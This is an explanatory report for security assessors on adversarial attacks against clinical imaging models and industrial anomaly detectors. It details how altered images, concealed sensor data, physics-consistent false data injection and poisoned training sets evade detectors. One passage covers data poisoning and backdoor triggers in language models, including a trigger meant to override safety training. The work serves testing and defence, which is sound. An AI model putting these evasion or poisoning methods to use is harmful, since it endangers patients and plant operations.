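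Medical models that answer questions about images are also vulnerable. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned in the ordinary way fell to about 25% accuracy under PGD, although retraining on altered images helped considerably. Attacks are harder to score when the output is text. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which tests general rather than clinical models, counts an attack as successful when the answer differs significantly from the expected one. Anyone testing a clinical model this way has to decide beforehand which differences would change a patient's care.

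Suppliers may offer results on blurred or noisy images as evidence of robustness. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) is a thorough benchmark of this kind, with 40 types of disturbance across eight kinds of imaging. On one question-answering task, the medical models' performance fell by less than 20%, while that of the general-purpose Gemini-2.5-flash fell by 54%. Such results help predict how a model will handle images from a poor scanner, but they are weak evidence of resistance to attacks. The pathology models, for example, tolerated random noise but failed on the calculated pattern.

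### Whether clinicians noticed

Many papers claim, with little evidence, that their changes to inputs are imperceptible. Finlayson and colleagues judged this themselves in 2018, and *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) relied on visual inspection of chest X-rays altered with ε = 0.021. The changes probably were hard to see, but inspection by people who know what they are comparing is a poor test of whether a radiologist would notice them at work.

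Pal and colleagues asked a clinician to assess the altered images. The clinician's diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of them in the single-disease task and 73.8% in the task with 15 labels. The researchers call this an initial assessment and want several radiologists to repeat it. For the roughly 26% of images in the 15-label task where the clinician's reading changed, the generator may have altered the visible signs of disease, and a classifier that changed its answer might have been right to do so. A tester should remove these images before calculating a failure rate.

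In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a generative network to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them, then gave 80 scans to three radiologists without telling them that any had been altered. By the paper's counts, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added tumour and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans where the network had removed it. A prize-winning screening model was wrong on all 30 additions and 26 of the 30 removals, although the paper's text gives its failure rate as 100%.

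The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. According to the results section, additions still succeeded 70% of the time and removals 90%, but the introduction gives 60% and 87%. Both sets of figures are imprecise because there were only five scans of each type. Crude forgery worked much less well. One radiologist recognised all ten scans with a pasted-in tumour, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

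Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, ran a similar test on mammograms. The model misclassified the altered images in 251 of the 363 cases it had first classified correctly (69.1%). Five breast radiologists, asked to say which images were real, caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After looking at 100 pairs of real and fake images, one radiologist's detection rate rose from 35% to 51%, while the least experienced radiologist's fell from 44% to 27%. Another caught more fakes but recognised fewer real images (49%, down from 65%).

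Both studies measure how convincing a forgery is. Like the erased tumour in the hospital example, they support using file signatures and access controls more than making the model more robust.

In an evasion test, readers should diagnose each image, as in Pal and colleagues' study, and say whether anything looks altered, as in Zhou and colleagues' study. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* offers a good design. Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience saw real and artificial X-rays one at a time, in random order, without knowing how many were artificial. The set should include borderline cases because, as Finlayson and colleagues warn, a fraudster would choose images on which experts already disagree.

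### How a test can flatter a model

The most common mistake in these tests is probably relying on one weak attack. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* cites a lung-scan study in which changing a single pixel reduced accuracy by 2–3%, while FGSM reduced it by 36%. A supplier who ran only the single-pixel attack could have presented the model as robust.

FGSM results can be misleading in the same way. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) had AI agents write and run a set of security tests on clinical models. Two of the three agents succeeded in all 18 of their runs, for $12 and $8 in total, so the tests have evidently become cheap to run. But the specification uses only one-step FGSM to score gradient robustness, one part of its Security Posture Score, and the hardened models had been trained on inputs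 altered with FGSM. A good score might mean only that a model had learned to resist one-step FGSM.

To detect a weak attack, the tester can give it more steps and more random starts. If accuracy keeps falling, the earlier result overstated the model's robustness. Another warning sign is that FGSM, a one-step attack, does more damage than PGD at the same ε, since PGD can search everywhere that FGSM can reach. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, FGSM did more damage than PGD in three of six comparisons. The FGSM images were much more distorted, so the two attacks may have had different budgets. Even so, PGD lowered one classifier's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson and colleagues had lowered theirs to 0.000. A gap that large is a reason to check the attack settings before concluding that the classifier is robust.

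A model can also lack useful gradients without being any harder to fool. Suppose the three-feature model's software rounds its output to "flag" or "no flag" before the tester calculates the gradient. A tiny change to the breathing rate then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing. Submitting the harmful record in the table still removes the patient's flag. Defences that blur, round or randomise inputs can accidentally have a similar effect.

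Hidden gradients show up when an attack that uses only queries succeeds where a white-box attack failed, despite the white-box tester having more information. The tester can also raise the perturbation limit ε until it covers the full range of values. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because the attack could replace the whole image. If it doesn't, the search is broken. When a rounding step hides the gradients, the usual remedy is to replace it with a smooth approximation while calculating them. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that other researchers had quickly broken a series of promising defences that depended on hidden gradients.

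Testing a model with attacks built on a surrogate overstates its robustness when the two models differ. The skin classifier still classified 37.9% of images correctly under the surrogate attack but none under the direct attack, even though the surrogate had the same architecture. Differences in design and training data can widen this gap.

If an altered image reliably fools the surrogate but not the target, the tester should try several surrogates and report the worst result. Wang and colleagues found that optimising an attack against a varied group of models made it work more evenly on models outside the group. They also found that the settings that did the most damage to the attacker's own model did not transfer best, so a tester who tunes an attack only on the surrogate may weaken it against the target.

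The last fault is testing a defence only against attackers who do not know about it. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for radiology that disturbs each image slightly and compares the predictions before and after. An ordinary altered scan tends to be detectable because its wrong prediction changes when the image is disturbed. The paper reports very high detection rates and claims "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

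An assessor should test that claim. An attacker who knows about the detector would look for a scan whose prediction is wrong and stays the same when the detector disturbs the scan. In a white-box test, the assessor can search for such scans by adding a second term to the loss that penalises any difference between the predictions before and after the disturbance, averaged over many random disturbances. The search may fail, or it may need a change large enough for a radiologist to notice. Either result would be real evidence for the defence. If a supplier does not report what its attackers knew about the defence, or if all its altered images came from attacks on the unprotected model, the detection rate applies only to attackers who do not know about the detector.

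## Testing industrial models with altered sensor data

Sensor readings from a plant have to agree with one another, as the leads of an ECG do. A tank's level depends on its inflow and outflow, a running pump should produce a flow, and controllers react to the readings they receive. An attacker may also control the data from only a few sensors and actuators. A test that ignores these limits can exaggerate the danger, although an attacker who understands them can often work within them.

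### One false level reading

The level in a tank has to match the flows. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* gives the rule for a tank with a constant cross-section:

A × (change in level) = (inflow − outflow) × (time elapsed)

A is the tank's cross-sectional area. If A is 2 m², the inflow is 6 m³ an hour and the outflow is 2 m³ an hour, the level rises by 10 cm in three minutes. An intruder who wants the tank to overflow freezes the level reading that goes to the anomaly detector.

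| Readings sent to the detector | Inflow | Outflow | Rise that the flows imply | Rise reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 6 | 2 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Level frozen | 6 | 2 | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| Level frozen, inflow falsified | 2 | 2 | 0 cm | 0 cm |

The third set of readings satisfies the rule, but the inlet valve's position reading is still wide open, which normally means an inflow of 6. The intruder therefore has to falsify the valve position too, and perhaps a flow meter further upstream. This continues until the intruder runs out of channels or reaches one that the detector does not compare with the others.

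The intruder's task is harder if the controller receives the same false readings as the detector, because the controller will act on them and change the flows. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which the false data had to cause the physical damage and fool the detector at the same time. The researchers in that study found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states. The assessor should therefore check on the map whether an attacker can alter only the detector's copy of the data.

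Physical rules catch only some attacks. They apply only where the plant has meters, and switching a pump or valve can briefly break them. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, five rules derived from normal data detected 12 of the 35 attacks in the SWaT recordings, and nine rules detected 20. (Papers count the SWaT attacks differently, with totals from 35 to 41.)

The protection also weakens as an attacker controls more sensors. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured this on Melbourne's pedestrian counters, using the rule that people who enter a street must also leave it. An attacker who controlled one counter could make the system misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian-hours, and the rule cut this to 4.3%. With twenty counters, the rule reduced the error only from 62.8% to about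 51%. Water in pipes follows such a rule more strictly than pedestrians do, so the percentages will differ in an industrial plant, but the pattern probably holds.

### Hiding below the alarm threshold

Many industrial detectors work by reconstruction. A neural network learns to reproduce normal readings, so it tends to reproduce abnormal ones badly. The detector compares each reading xᵢ with its reconstruction x̂ᵢ and averages the squared differences over all n channels:

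error = (1/n) · Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

The alarm threshold might be the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. Many detectors also average the error over several time steps to avoid false alarms from brief disturbances.

To hide an attack, the intruder adds a change δᵢ to each channel they control and looks for changes that bring the error below the threshold. For every other channel, δᵢ is zero. In a plant, the list of controlled channels limits the attack much as the perturbation budget ε limits changes to an image, but a test should also keep each altered reading within its sensor's normal range.

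Suppose a detector of this kind monitors four channels of the tank with a threshold of 0.05. The middle columns give the difference between each reading and its reconstruction.

| | Level | Inflow | Outflow | Valve | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings during the attack | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Level altered carelessly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | Yes |
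| Level altered carefully | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | No |

In the second row, the false level makes the network predict different flows, so the differences grow on channels the intruder did not alter. The third row also points to a weakness of averaging, because in a plant with 80 channels, a single badly wrong reading adds only one eightieth of its squared difference to the error. A separate threshold for each channel would catch more of these readings but probably raise more false alarms.

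### The first constrained tests

Most adversarial research on industrial control systems has examined evasion rather than contaminated training data, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). Two papers that first appeared in 2019 tested what an attacker can do with only some of the sensor channels.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) used two water distribution datasets. BATADAL is a simulated city network with 43 channels, and WADI is a physical testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82 channels. They compared three ways of hiding an attack. A replay attack sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. A white-box attacker repeatedly adjusts the channels with the largest reconstruction errors. A black-box attacker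 knows almost nothing about the detector, but trains a separate network on intercepted normal data and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal.

| Detector's recall | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay, all channels | 0 | 0.07 |
| White-box, all channels | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Black-box, all channels | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay, one controller's channels | 0.36 | 0.64 |
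| White-box, one controller's channels | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box, one controller's channels | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Black-box, can also read only those channels | 0.39 | 0.45 |

On WADI, the white-box attacker cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering only four well-chosen sensors out of 82. The black-box attacker, with access to all channels, reduced recall to 0.24 using only 16 hours of normal readings.

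Replay can help an attacker who controls only a few channels. On WADI, it began to help with about three channels, and in BATADAL, replaying one controller's channels lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.36. In another BATADAL experiment, replay helped only with at least 40 of the 43 channels. The paper concludes that replay works against an attacker who controls less than 95% of the channels, because the replayed readings conflict with the live ones, but this is too general. An assessor should include replay in the test even for an attacker with few channels, since it takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the detector.

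Erba and colleagues also ran their detector live on the WADI testbed. It caught four of five physical manipulations, and both of their methods then hid all of them. The black-box method needed about five milliseconds per set of readings, well within the ten seconds between sets. However, the live trial gave the attacker access to every channel and only simulated the interception of data, so it does not show that someone with access to only four sensors could do the same in a running plant.

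Zizzo and colleagues attacked a different kind of detector on SWaT. It predicts the next reading on each channel and raises an alarm if the accumulated prediction error on any channel exceeds a threshold. They assumed an attacker who knew the detector completely and could predict how the plant would behave, apart from random sensor noise.

| | Continuous sensors only | Sensors, pumps and valves |
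|---|---|---|
| Channels monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that the researchers hid | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of channels needed | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden attacks that also fooled a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

The attacks needed so few channels because a false reading also influences the detector's later predictions. An attack meant to empty a tank caused alarms on four channels, and false data from a single level sensor silenced all four. This influence on predictions also makes the search difficult, because every change to a reading changes the predictions it has to match. Sensor noise that the attacker could not predict caused all three failures. The last row suggests that retraining a detector offers some protection against attacks prepared on the old version, but not enough to rely on.

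These averages should be applied cautiously to the dishonest supervisor in the earlier example, who could alter three sensors. With continuous sensors only, attacks that caused alarms on fewer than six channels required 1.4 compromised channels on average, while the others required 5.63. Zizzo and colleagues also left out the chemical sensors, many of which had drifted outside the range of the training data. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the supervisor could hide a chemical underdose, and the plant would have to test this on its own detector.

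### False data that obey the physics

Power grids are the clearest example of an attacker working within the physical rules. Grid operators estimate the state of the network, x, from many measurements, z. In the simplified linear model, z = Hx plus noise, where H describes how the measurements depend on the state. A standard check uses the residual, z − Hx̂, where x̂ is the estimated state. The residual is large when the measurements do not fit any plausible state.

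Suppose an attacker adds a = Hc to the measurements. The measurements then look as they would if the true state were x + c. The estimate shifts by c and the residual stays the same, so the check detects nothing. A detector trained on data might still flag the combination as unusual. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested this on a standard model network with 14 nodes. The detector reached a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.97 on ordinary attacks. The score fell to 0.33 when the attacker searched for physically feasible data that would also evade the detector. In a version where parts of the network had no meters, recall dropped to 0.26, and training the detector on such attacks only partly restored it.

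Giving a detector physical knowledge makes it harder to evade. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026) compared eight attacks on ten learned detectors, and the best detector used physical relations between measurements. On average, attacks evaded it only 10.8% of the time, but the strongest evaded it 73.8% of the time. Reporting only the average would badly understate the risk from a capable attacker. The study also ran two residual checks, and in one scenario an attack passed one of them 95.8% of the time but evaded the learned detectors only 11.7% of the time. A plant that uses both residual checks and learned detectors should test each separately, and then test whether one attack can evade both.

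An attacker can also change when data arrive without changing the values. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) studied detectors that summarise network traffic over fixed periods. They slightly shifted the timing of packets, which moved some packets into a neighbouring period and changed the summary. The attack required no queries to the detector, but it worked only on traffic with enough packets. The experiments did not cover detectors that read process data, but delayed readings are worth including in tests of any detector that groups data by time.

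### Maintenance, inspection and control models

A predictive maintenance model estimates the condition of equipment from sensor data. In an example about a generator, CISA and its partners name premature replacement as the risk if the model is wrong. An attacker who wants to cause damage would instead want the model to rate a machine as healthy when it is about to fail.

Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, looked for such errors on a hydraulic rig with 17 channels. Models predicted the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, while an anomaly detector checked the sensor data. The researchers wanted to know how much an attacker has to disturb the detector to cause a given amount of harm:

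Γ = the smallest ‖Jb‖ for which u·b = 1

Here b is the change to the attacker's channels, J describes how the detector responds to it, and u describes how the condition estimate responds. Suppose two sensors measure a cooler's temperature. The detector checks the difference between them, and the maintenance model uses their average. If an attacker lowers one reading by 2 degrees, the difference changes and the detector reacts. If the attacker lowers both by 2 degrees, the difference stays the same but the average falls, making the cooler appear healthier than it is. In this case Γ is zero.

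The rig's detector caught 82.8% of random changes to single channels. But for 64.7% of the combinations of model and compromised channels that the researchers examined, some small coordinated change could, to a first approximation, change the condition estimate without triggering the detector. The size of this blind spot depends on the detector's settings. This detector used eight combinations of the sensor features, and a version that used all 85 had no exact blind spots. A low Γ does not guarantee a working attack, so the researchers checked each candidate with the full system.

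Γ is useful for deciding what to test first. Among 680 cases with 94 confirmed failures, the ten with the lowest Γ included a median of four failures, compared with none for the first ten in random order. The first ten also included four failures when cases were ranked by how strongly the condition estimate responds to the attacker's channels. An assessor could therefore start with this simpler ranking and calculate Γ to identify which weaknesses in the detector are responsible for the failures.

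A model that inspects tablets through a camera is an image classifier, so the gradient tests for scans apply if an attacker can alter the image files. An attacker who can reach only the product or the lamp needs a physical change, such as a mark or a reflection, that still fools the model as the tablet moves along the belt. A limit on how much each pixel can change describes such attacks poorly, so the tester should make the physical changes on real samples and photograph each one several times under normal variations in lighting.

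A learned controller needs a different kind of test because each action changes the inputs to its next decision. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Some attacks disturb the inputs only when the controller strongly prefers one action. In others, the attacker predicts the controller's next actions and steers it towards a harmful state over several steps. The share of individual decisions that go wrong is therefore a poor measure of safety. A better test runs the controller under attack for a long period and records the worst state the process reaches, such as the highest tank level. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems with it can escalate before operators notice.

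Pasikhani and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker. On a physical liquid-mixing testbed, it learned to time small disturbances that wear out equipment and reduce product quality. An attacker with no knowledge of the neural-network detectors cut their recall by 17% to 28%, and one with full knowledge cut it by up to 99.95%. The researchers did not test detectors based on physical rules. They expect the method to suit fast motion control less well than batch processes such as blending and dosing, where normal variation can hide small delays.

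### From 36 attacks to 117,960

To test whether altered sensor data can conceal a physical attack, researchers need an attack to conceal. Engineers designed 36 for SWaT by hand, which took a long time, and some of their early attempts had no effect on the plant. In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (August 2025), Umer, Ahmed and colleagues generated many more automatically.

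The researchers used association rule mining, a technique that finds conditions that tend to occur together, such as "when these two valves are shut and this pump is off, that valve is open". They applied it to the recordings of the 36 attacks and found 835,020 patterns. Most of these described parts of the plant that were working normally during the attacks, so they removed the 717,060 that were also rules of normal operation, leaving 117,960 attack patterns. They then tried 24 of these on the running testbed. Nineteen had a harmful or disruptive effect, two had no visible effect, and three described what the plant was already doing.

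The success rate is encouraging, but it comes from only 24 trials. If those were a random sample, the share of all patterns that work could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 93%. The method also produces combinations that an engineer might not think of, since some involve up to 14 devices.

But test coverage grew much less than the number of patterns did. All the patterns come from the same 36 attacks, and many are variations on one another. Of the 24 patterns in the live trial, four threatened to overflow the same raw water tank and another three stopped the same feed tank from filling. The method also reduced the plant to 15 variables with two values each, such as open or closed, so it cannot represent an attack that shifts a sensor reading by 1% a day, as a careful insider might do. The researchers did not run any detector against the patterns, so nobody knows how many would expose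 a weakness that the original 36 attacks did not.

A better measure of coverage would count different kinds of behaviour. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) sort attack data into five kinds of behaviour: drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and rapid switching. On SWaT, a simple classifier scored a macro F1 of 85.44% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 37.84% when it had to identify the behaviour. The second task is harder, so the drop does not mean that the classifier missed every attack whose behaviour it misidentified, but it does show that a classifier can score well overall and still do poorly on particular behaviours.

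An assessor could make a grid of these five behaviours against SWaT's six process stages, giving 30 cells, and choose a few attacks for each cell that makes physical sense. A hundred attacks chosen this way would probably reveal more than a hundred drawn at random from the 117,960, because they would be certain to include drift. The large collection is still useful for filling the cells that involve pumps and valves, and for checking whether a weakness found with one pattern extends to its variations.

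### Testing without endangering the plant

CISA and its partners advise operators to test first on infrastructure built for testing, where simple setups allow quick repetition, and then on more realistic systems outside production. These include hardware-in-the-loop systems, which connect real control equipment to a simulated process. Operators should test in production only after sufficient testing elsewhere. Starting with recorded data takes even fewer resources, and most of the studies above relied on such data.

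| Stage | What it adds | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Thousands of repeatable tests at little cost | How controllers and operators would have reacted to the false readings |
| Simulation | The effect of false readings on valves, flows and later readings | Effects that the simulation leaves out, such as wear or unusual sensor noise |
| Hardware in the loop | Real controllers, with their timing and safety interlocks | Errors in the simulated process, and how busy operators would respond |
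| Production | The actual equipment, connections and staff | The outcome of attacks too dangerous to try, and conditions that do not arise during the test |

Recorded data can make an attack look easier than it is. If a false level reading would have made a controller close a valve, the recorded flows will not show the resulting change. The data can also leave out practical obstacles. Interlocks on the testbed prevented Umer and colleagues from launching some of their attack patterns until they had started a particular pump or opened a valve.

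Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, point out that a simulation gradually becomes less accurate as the plant's equipment wears or is reconfigured, and that an attacker could exploit the difference. Before relying on simulated results, the tester should run the simulation on recent normal data and compare its output with the plant's. CISA and its partners say that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling, and that operators should avoid exposing production data in test environments.

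The live trials on the SWaT testbed show why tests on production systems have to come last. Umer and colleagues limited each attack to between two and seven minutes to avoid serious faults. Even so, the water in one tank kept rising after an attack had ended and passed 1,000 mm, above the maximum of 800 mm. In a working plant, this could cause a flood.

The safest way to test a detector in a running plant is to send a copy of the live readings to a second copy of the detector and alter only the copied readings. The controllers and the operators' screens still receive the true data, so the test does not affect the process. It shows how the detector performs under current noise, drift and operating conditions, but not whether an attacker could get false readings into the system or how operators would respond to a missed alarm. Testing whether an attacker could get in false readings requires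 a separate penetration test, preferably during a planned shutdown. The plant can test the operators' response with an exercise on a training simulator, attended by a process engineer who knows the correct response.

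## Checking training data and model files for tampering

False sensor readings can hide an attack on a plant while it happens. If the plant stores those readings and retrains its anomaly detector on them, the new detector learns to treat the attack as normal. Hospitals face the same problem when they retrain on mislabelled scans. Plants and hospitals also load models that someone else trained.

### Four kinds of bad training data

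Data can be contaminated by accident. An engineer might export a month of "normal" readings and forget that it includes a day of faults. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found 49 pairs of identical images in a public collection of skin photographs. In 17 pairs, one copy was in the training data and the other in the test data. Such overlap makes a test too easy, but here removing the 17 test images changed the scores by less than 0.16 percentage points.

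Deliberate degradation, for instance by swapping labels, makes a model worse overall. A targeted error makes it fail on one group of cases, such as small tumours in patients from one clinic. A backdoor makes it fail only when an input contains the attacker's trigger.

An ordinary accuracy test can reveal the first two if the damage is large and the test data are clean, but it can easily miss a targeted error. Suppose a model reads 95% of scans correctly, and 10 of the 1,000 test scans belong to the targeted group. If the model fails on all ten, its accuracy falls to about 94%. With 1,000 scans, chance alone can move the result by about 1.4 points either way, so the drop would not stand out. To catch the error, the hospital would have to guess which group an attacker would choose and test it separately. A backdoor may not lower the score at all, since the test scans lack its trigger.

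### Attack records in a water plant's archive

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, a benchmark from August 2026, measures how contaminated training data affects detectors, using the SWaT water-treatment data. The researchers trained eleven detectors on normal records, then trained them again on copies contaminated in one of three ways. Random injection added attack records as if they were normal. Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise put small random errors into some of the normal records. The contaminated records equaled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training pool.

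The data contain 395,298 normal records, and 70% of them, about 276,709, went into training, so a 1% budget is about 2,767 records. If a data historian stores one record a second, that is equivalent to 46 minutes of attack data left in by mistake.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Attack records missed when clean | F1 after 1% random injection | Largest F1 loss in any condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a neural network that reads sequences) | 0.881 | 20% | 0.440 | 0.442 |
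| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 14% | 0.398 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 20% | 0.305 | 0.674 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.335 | 0.648 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.813 | 31% | 0.768 or more | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.733 or more | 0.000 |

The local outlier factor compares how densely training records surround a new reading with how densely they surround its 20 nearest training records. Once the training data include attack records, a similar attack has close neighbours and looks normal. The researchers trained this detector on 50,000 sampled records, so roughly 500 attack records were probably enough to cut its F1 score by more than half.

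PCA finds the combinations of channels that explain most of the variation in the data, and these barely change when 1% of the training records are attack records. An isolation forest builds 100 trees from 256 records each, so a typical tree would contain only two or three attack records. But the forest's stability is of limited value because it misses about 42% of attack records even when its training data are clean. PCA looks like the better compromise here, although it also misses nearly a third.

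Some features of the study probably exaggerate the damage. For most detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so neighbouring moments of one attack could appear in both the training and the test data. An injected record might then be almost a copy of a test record, which would hurt the neighbour-based detectors most. Other features make the results too favourable. The researchers reset every alarm threshold using clean, labelled data, which a plant with a contaminated archive may not have. They also tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others and used only one dataset.

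None of the contamination was optimised against a particular detector. That matters most for PCA, because in earlier work cited in the paper, deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors. Feature noise did little damage, but it was small and had no consistent direction, so the result is a poor guide to what the dishonest supervisor could do by shifting stored readings slightly in the same direction every day.

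A plant can repeat the experiment on its own detector in a few hours. The engineer adds 1% attack data, recorded or simulated, to a copy of the training set, retrains the detector, and compares the false-negative rates. A version with a slow, one-directional shift in the data is also worth testing.

### Poisoned medical models

Developers of language models collect more text than anyone can read. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on such a collection in a *Nature Medicine* article, which the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet summarises in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (short pieces of text), or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles and raised harmful output by 4.8%. Writing the text is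 evidently not the main difficulty, since the researchers had generated 150,000 false articles in a day.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. The researchers also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of biomedical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content and missed about 8%.

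Using a larger training set may not weaken a poisoning attack. Anthropic planted the same number of poisoned documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor worked about equally well at every size. The trigger only made the models produce nonsense, but Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that he worries about a trigger that makes a model abandon its safety training.

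Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, extend this argument to medicine generally. From 41 studies, they conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a model, whatever the size of the dataset. Their opening example, in which an insider adds 250 altered images to a training set of a million, is hypothetical, as are their eight attack scenarios. They rate their confidence in each scenario as medium or low. The paper doesn't show that such attacks have happened, or that 250 images would be enough to compromise any particular radiology model.

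Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, put a small white square in the corner of 1% of 4,708 chest X-rays, about 47 images, and changed their labels. A small imaging model trained on this data gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.9% of new images with the square. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for a model trained without poisoning. The images were only 28 pixels on a side, and anyone who looked at them closely could have seen the square.

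Hospitals with little data may instead adapt a foundation model, which an attacker can compromise with even fewer poisoned images. In prompt learning, the developer leaves the large model unchanged and trains only a short string of numbers, called a prompt, that goes in front of each diagnosis name. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *BAPLe++* with 32 images per diagnosis and poisoned 5% of them. With two diagnoses, that would be about three images. Their trigger combined a small patch in one corner with faint noise over the whole image.

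Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trigger worked on 82% to 100% of images. Accuracy on ordinary images usually stayed close to normal, although in one case it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, which an acceptance test should catch. A poisoned prompt could also work on a different model. Backdoors trained on MedCLIP stayed almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, but those trained on BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP.

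Khan and colleagues also tried a repair that trains a new prompt on clean images and pushes it away from the suspect one. The trigger's success rate fell from 99.6% to 5.1% in the best case, but was still 66.6% in the worst. This is probably because the noise was also optimised against the large model, which the repair leaves unchanged, so the trigger may still work partly as an evasion attack. The researchers have not yet tested the repair against an attacker who knows about it.

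### When hospitals train a model together

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without sharing patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends the parameter changes, called an update, to a coordinator, who combines the updates and sends the result back. The coordinator never sees the records, so nobody outside a hospital can audit its labels.

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors with five participants. On images of kidney tissue, a model trained with one method was 45.0% accurate with the attack and 46.0% without it, and the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. An accuracy test would probably not have revealed the backdoor, though a model that weak would not be accepted for clinical use anyway. With plain averaging of the updates, accuracy on bowel tissue fell from 84.7% to 18.7%. Any hospital would have rejected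 that model, so the attack's reported success rate of 99.9% is less concerning.

Coordinators can replace the average of participants' updates with a rule that limits the influence of unusual ones. Many of these rules need more participants than a medical project has. Krum, for example, keeps the update closest to its neighbours. It needs at least 2f + 3 participants to tolerate f hostile ones, so four hospitals cannot use it against even one attacker. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3, or seven hospitals for one attacker.

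Malkani tested eight rules on three medical datasets with four to six participants and found another problem when one hospital holds most of the data. A weighted median sorts the hospitals' proposed values for a parameter, adds up their shares of the data starting from the lowest value, and picks the value at which the total reaches half. A hospital with more than half the data always supplies that value. In the skin dataset, one centre held 53.4% of the training images, so it alone determined the model even when every participant was honest.

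The next table gives the results of that centre's attack. Malkani also trained the model without that centre, to separate the two causes of the loss.

| Rule (skin dataset) | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Points lost because the centre's honest data are missing | Further points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by size | 54.8 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median, unweighted | 44.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
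| Median, weighted by size | 48.9 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values, then weights) | 48.8 | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Multi-Krum (drops the most distant update, then weights) | 52.7 | 17.5 | 1.7 |

The unweighted median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all end up at 33 or 34 points under attack, and Multi-Krum does the least harm when nobody attacks. But it needs five hospitals, and in the runs without an attacker it completely ignored one hospital's data. Malkani advises choosing which updates to keep before applying any weights. The coordinator should also verify how many records each hospital has, because the experiments assumed honest counts and a hostile hospital could exaggerate its own.

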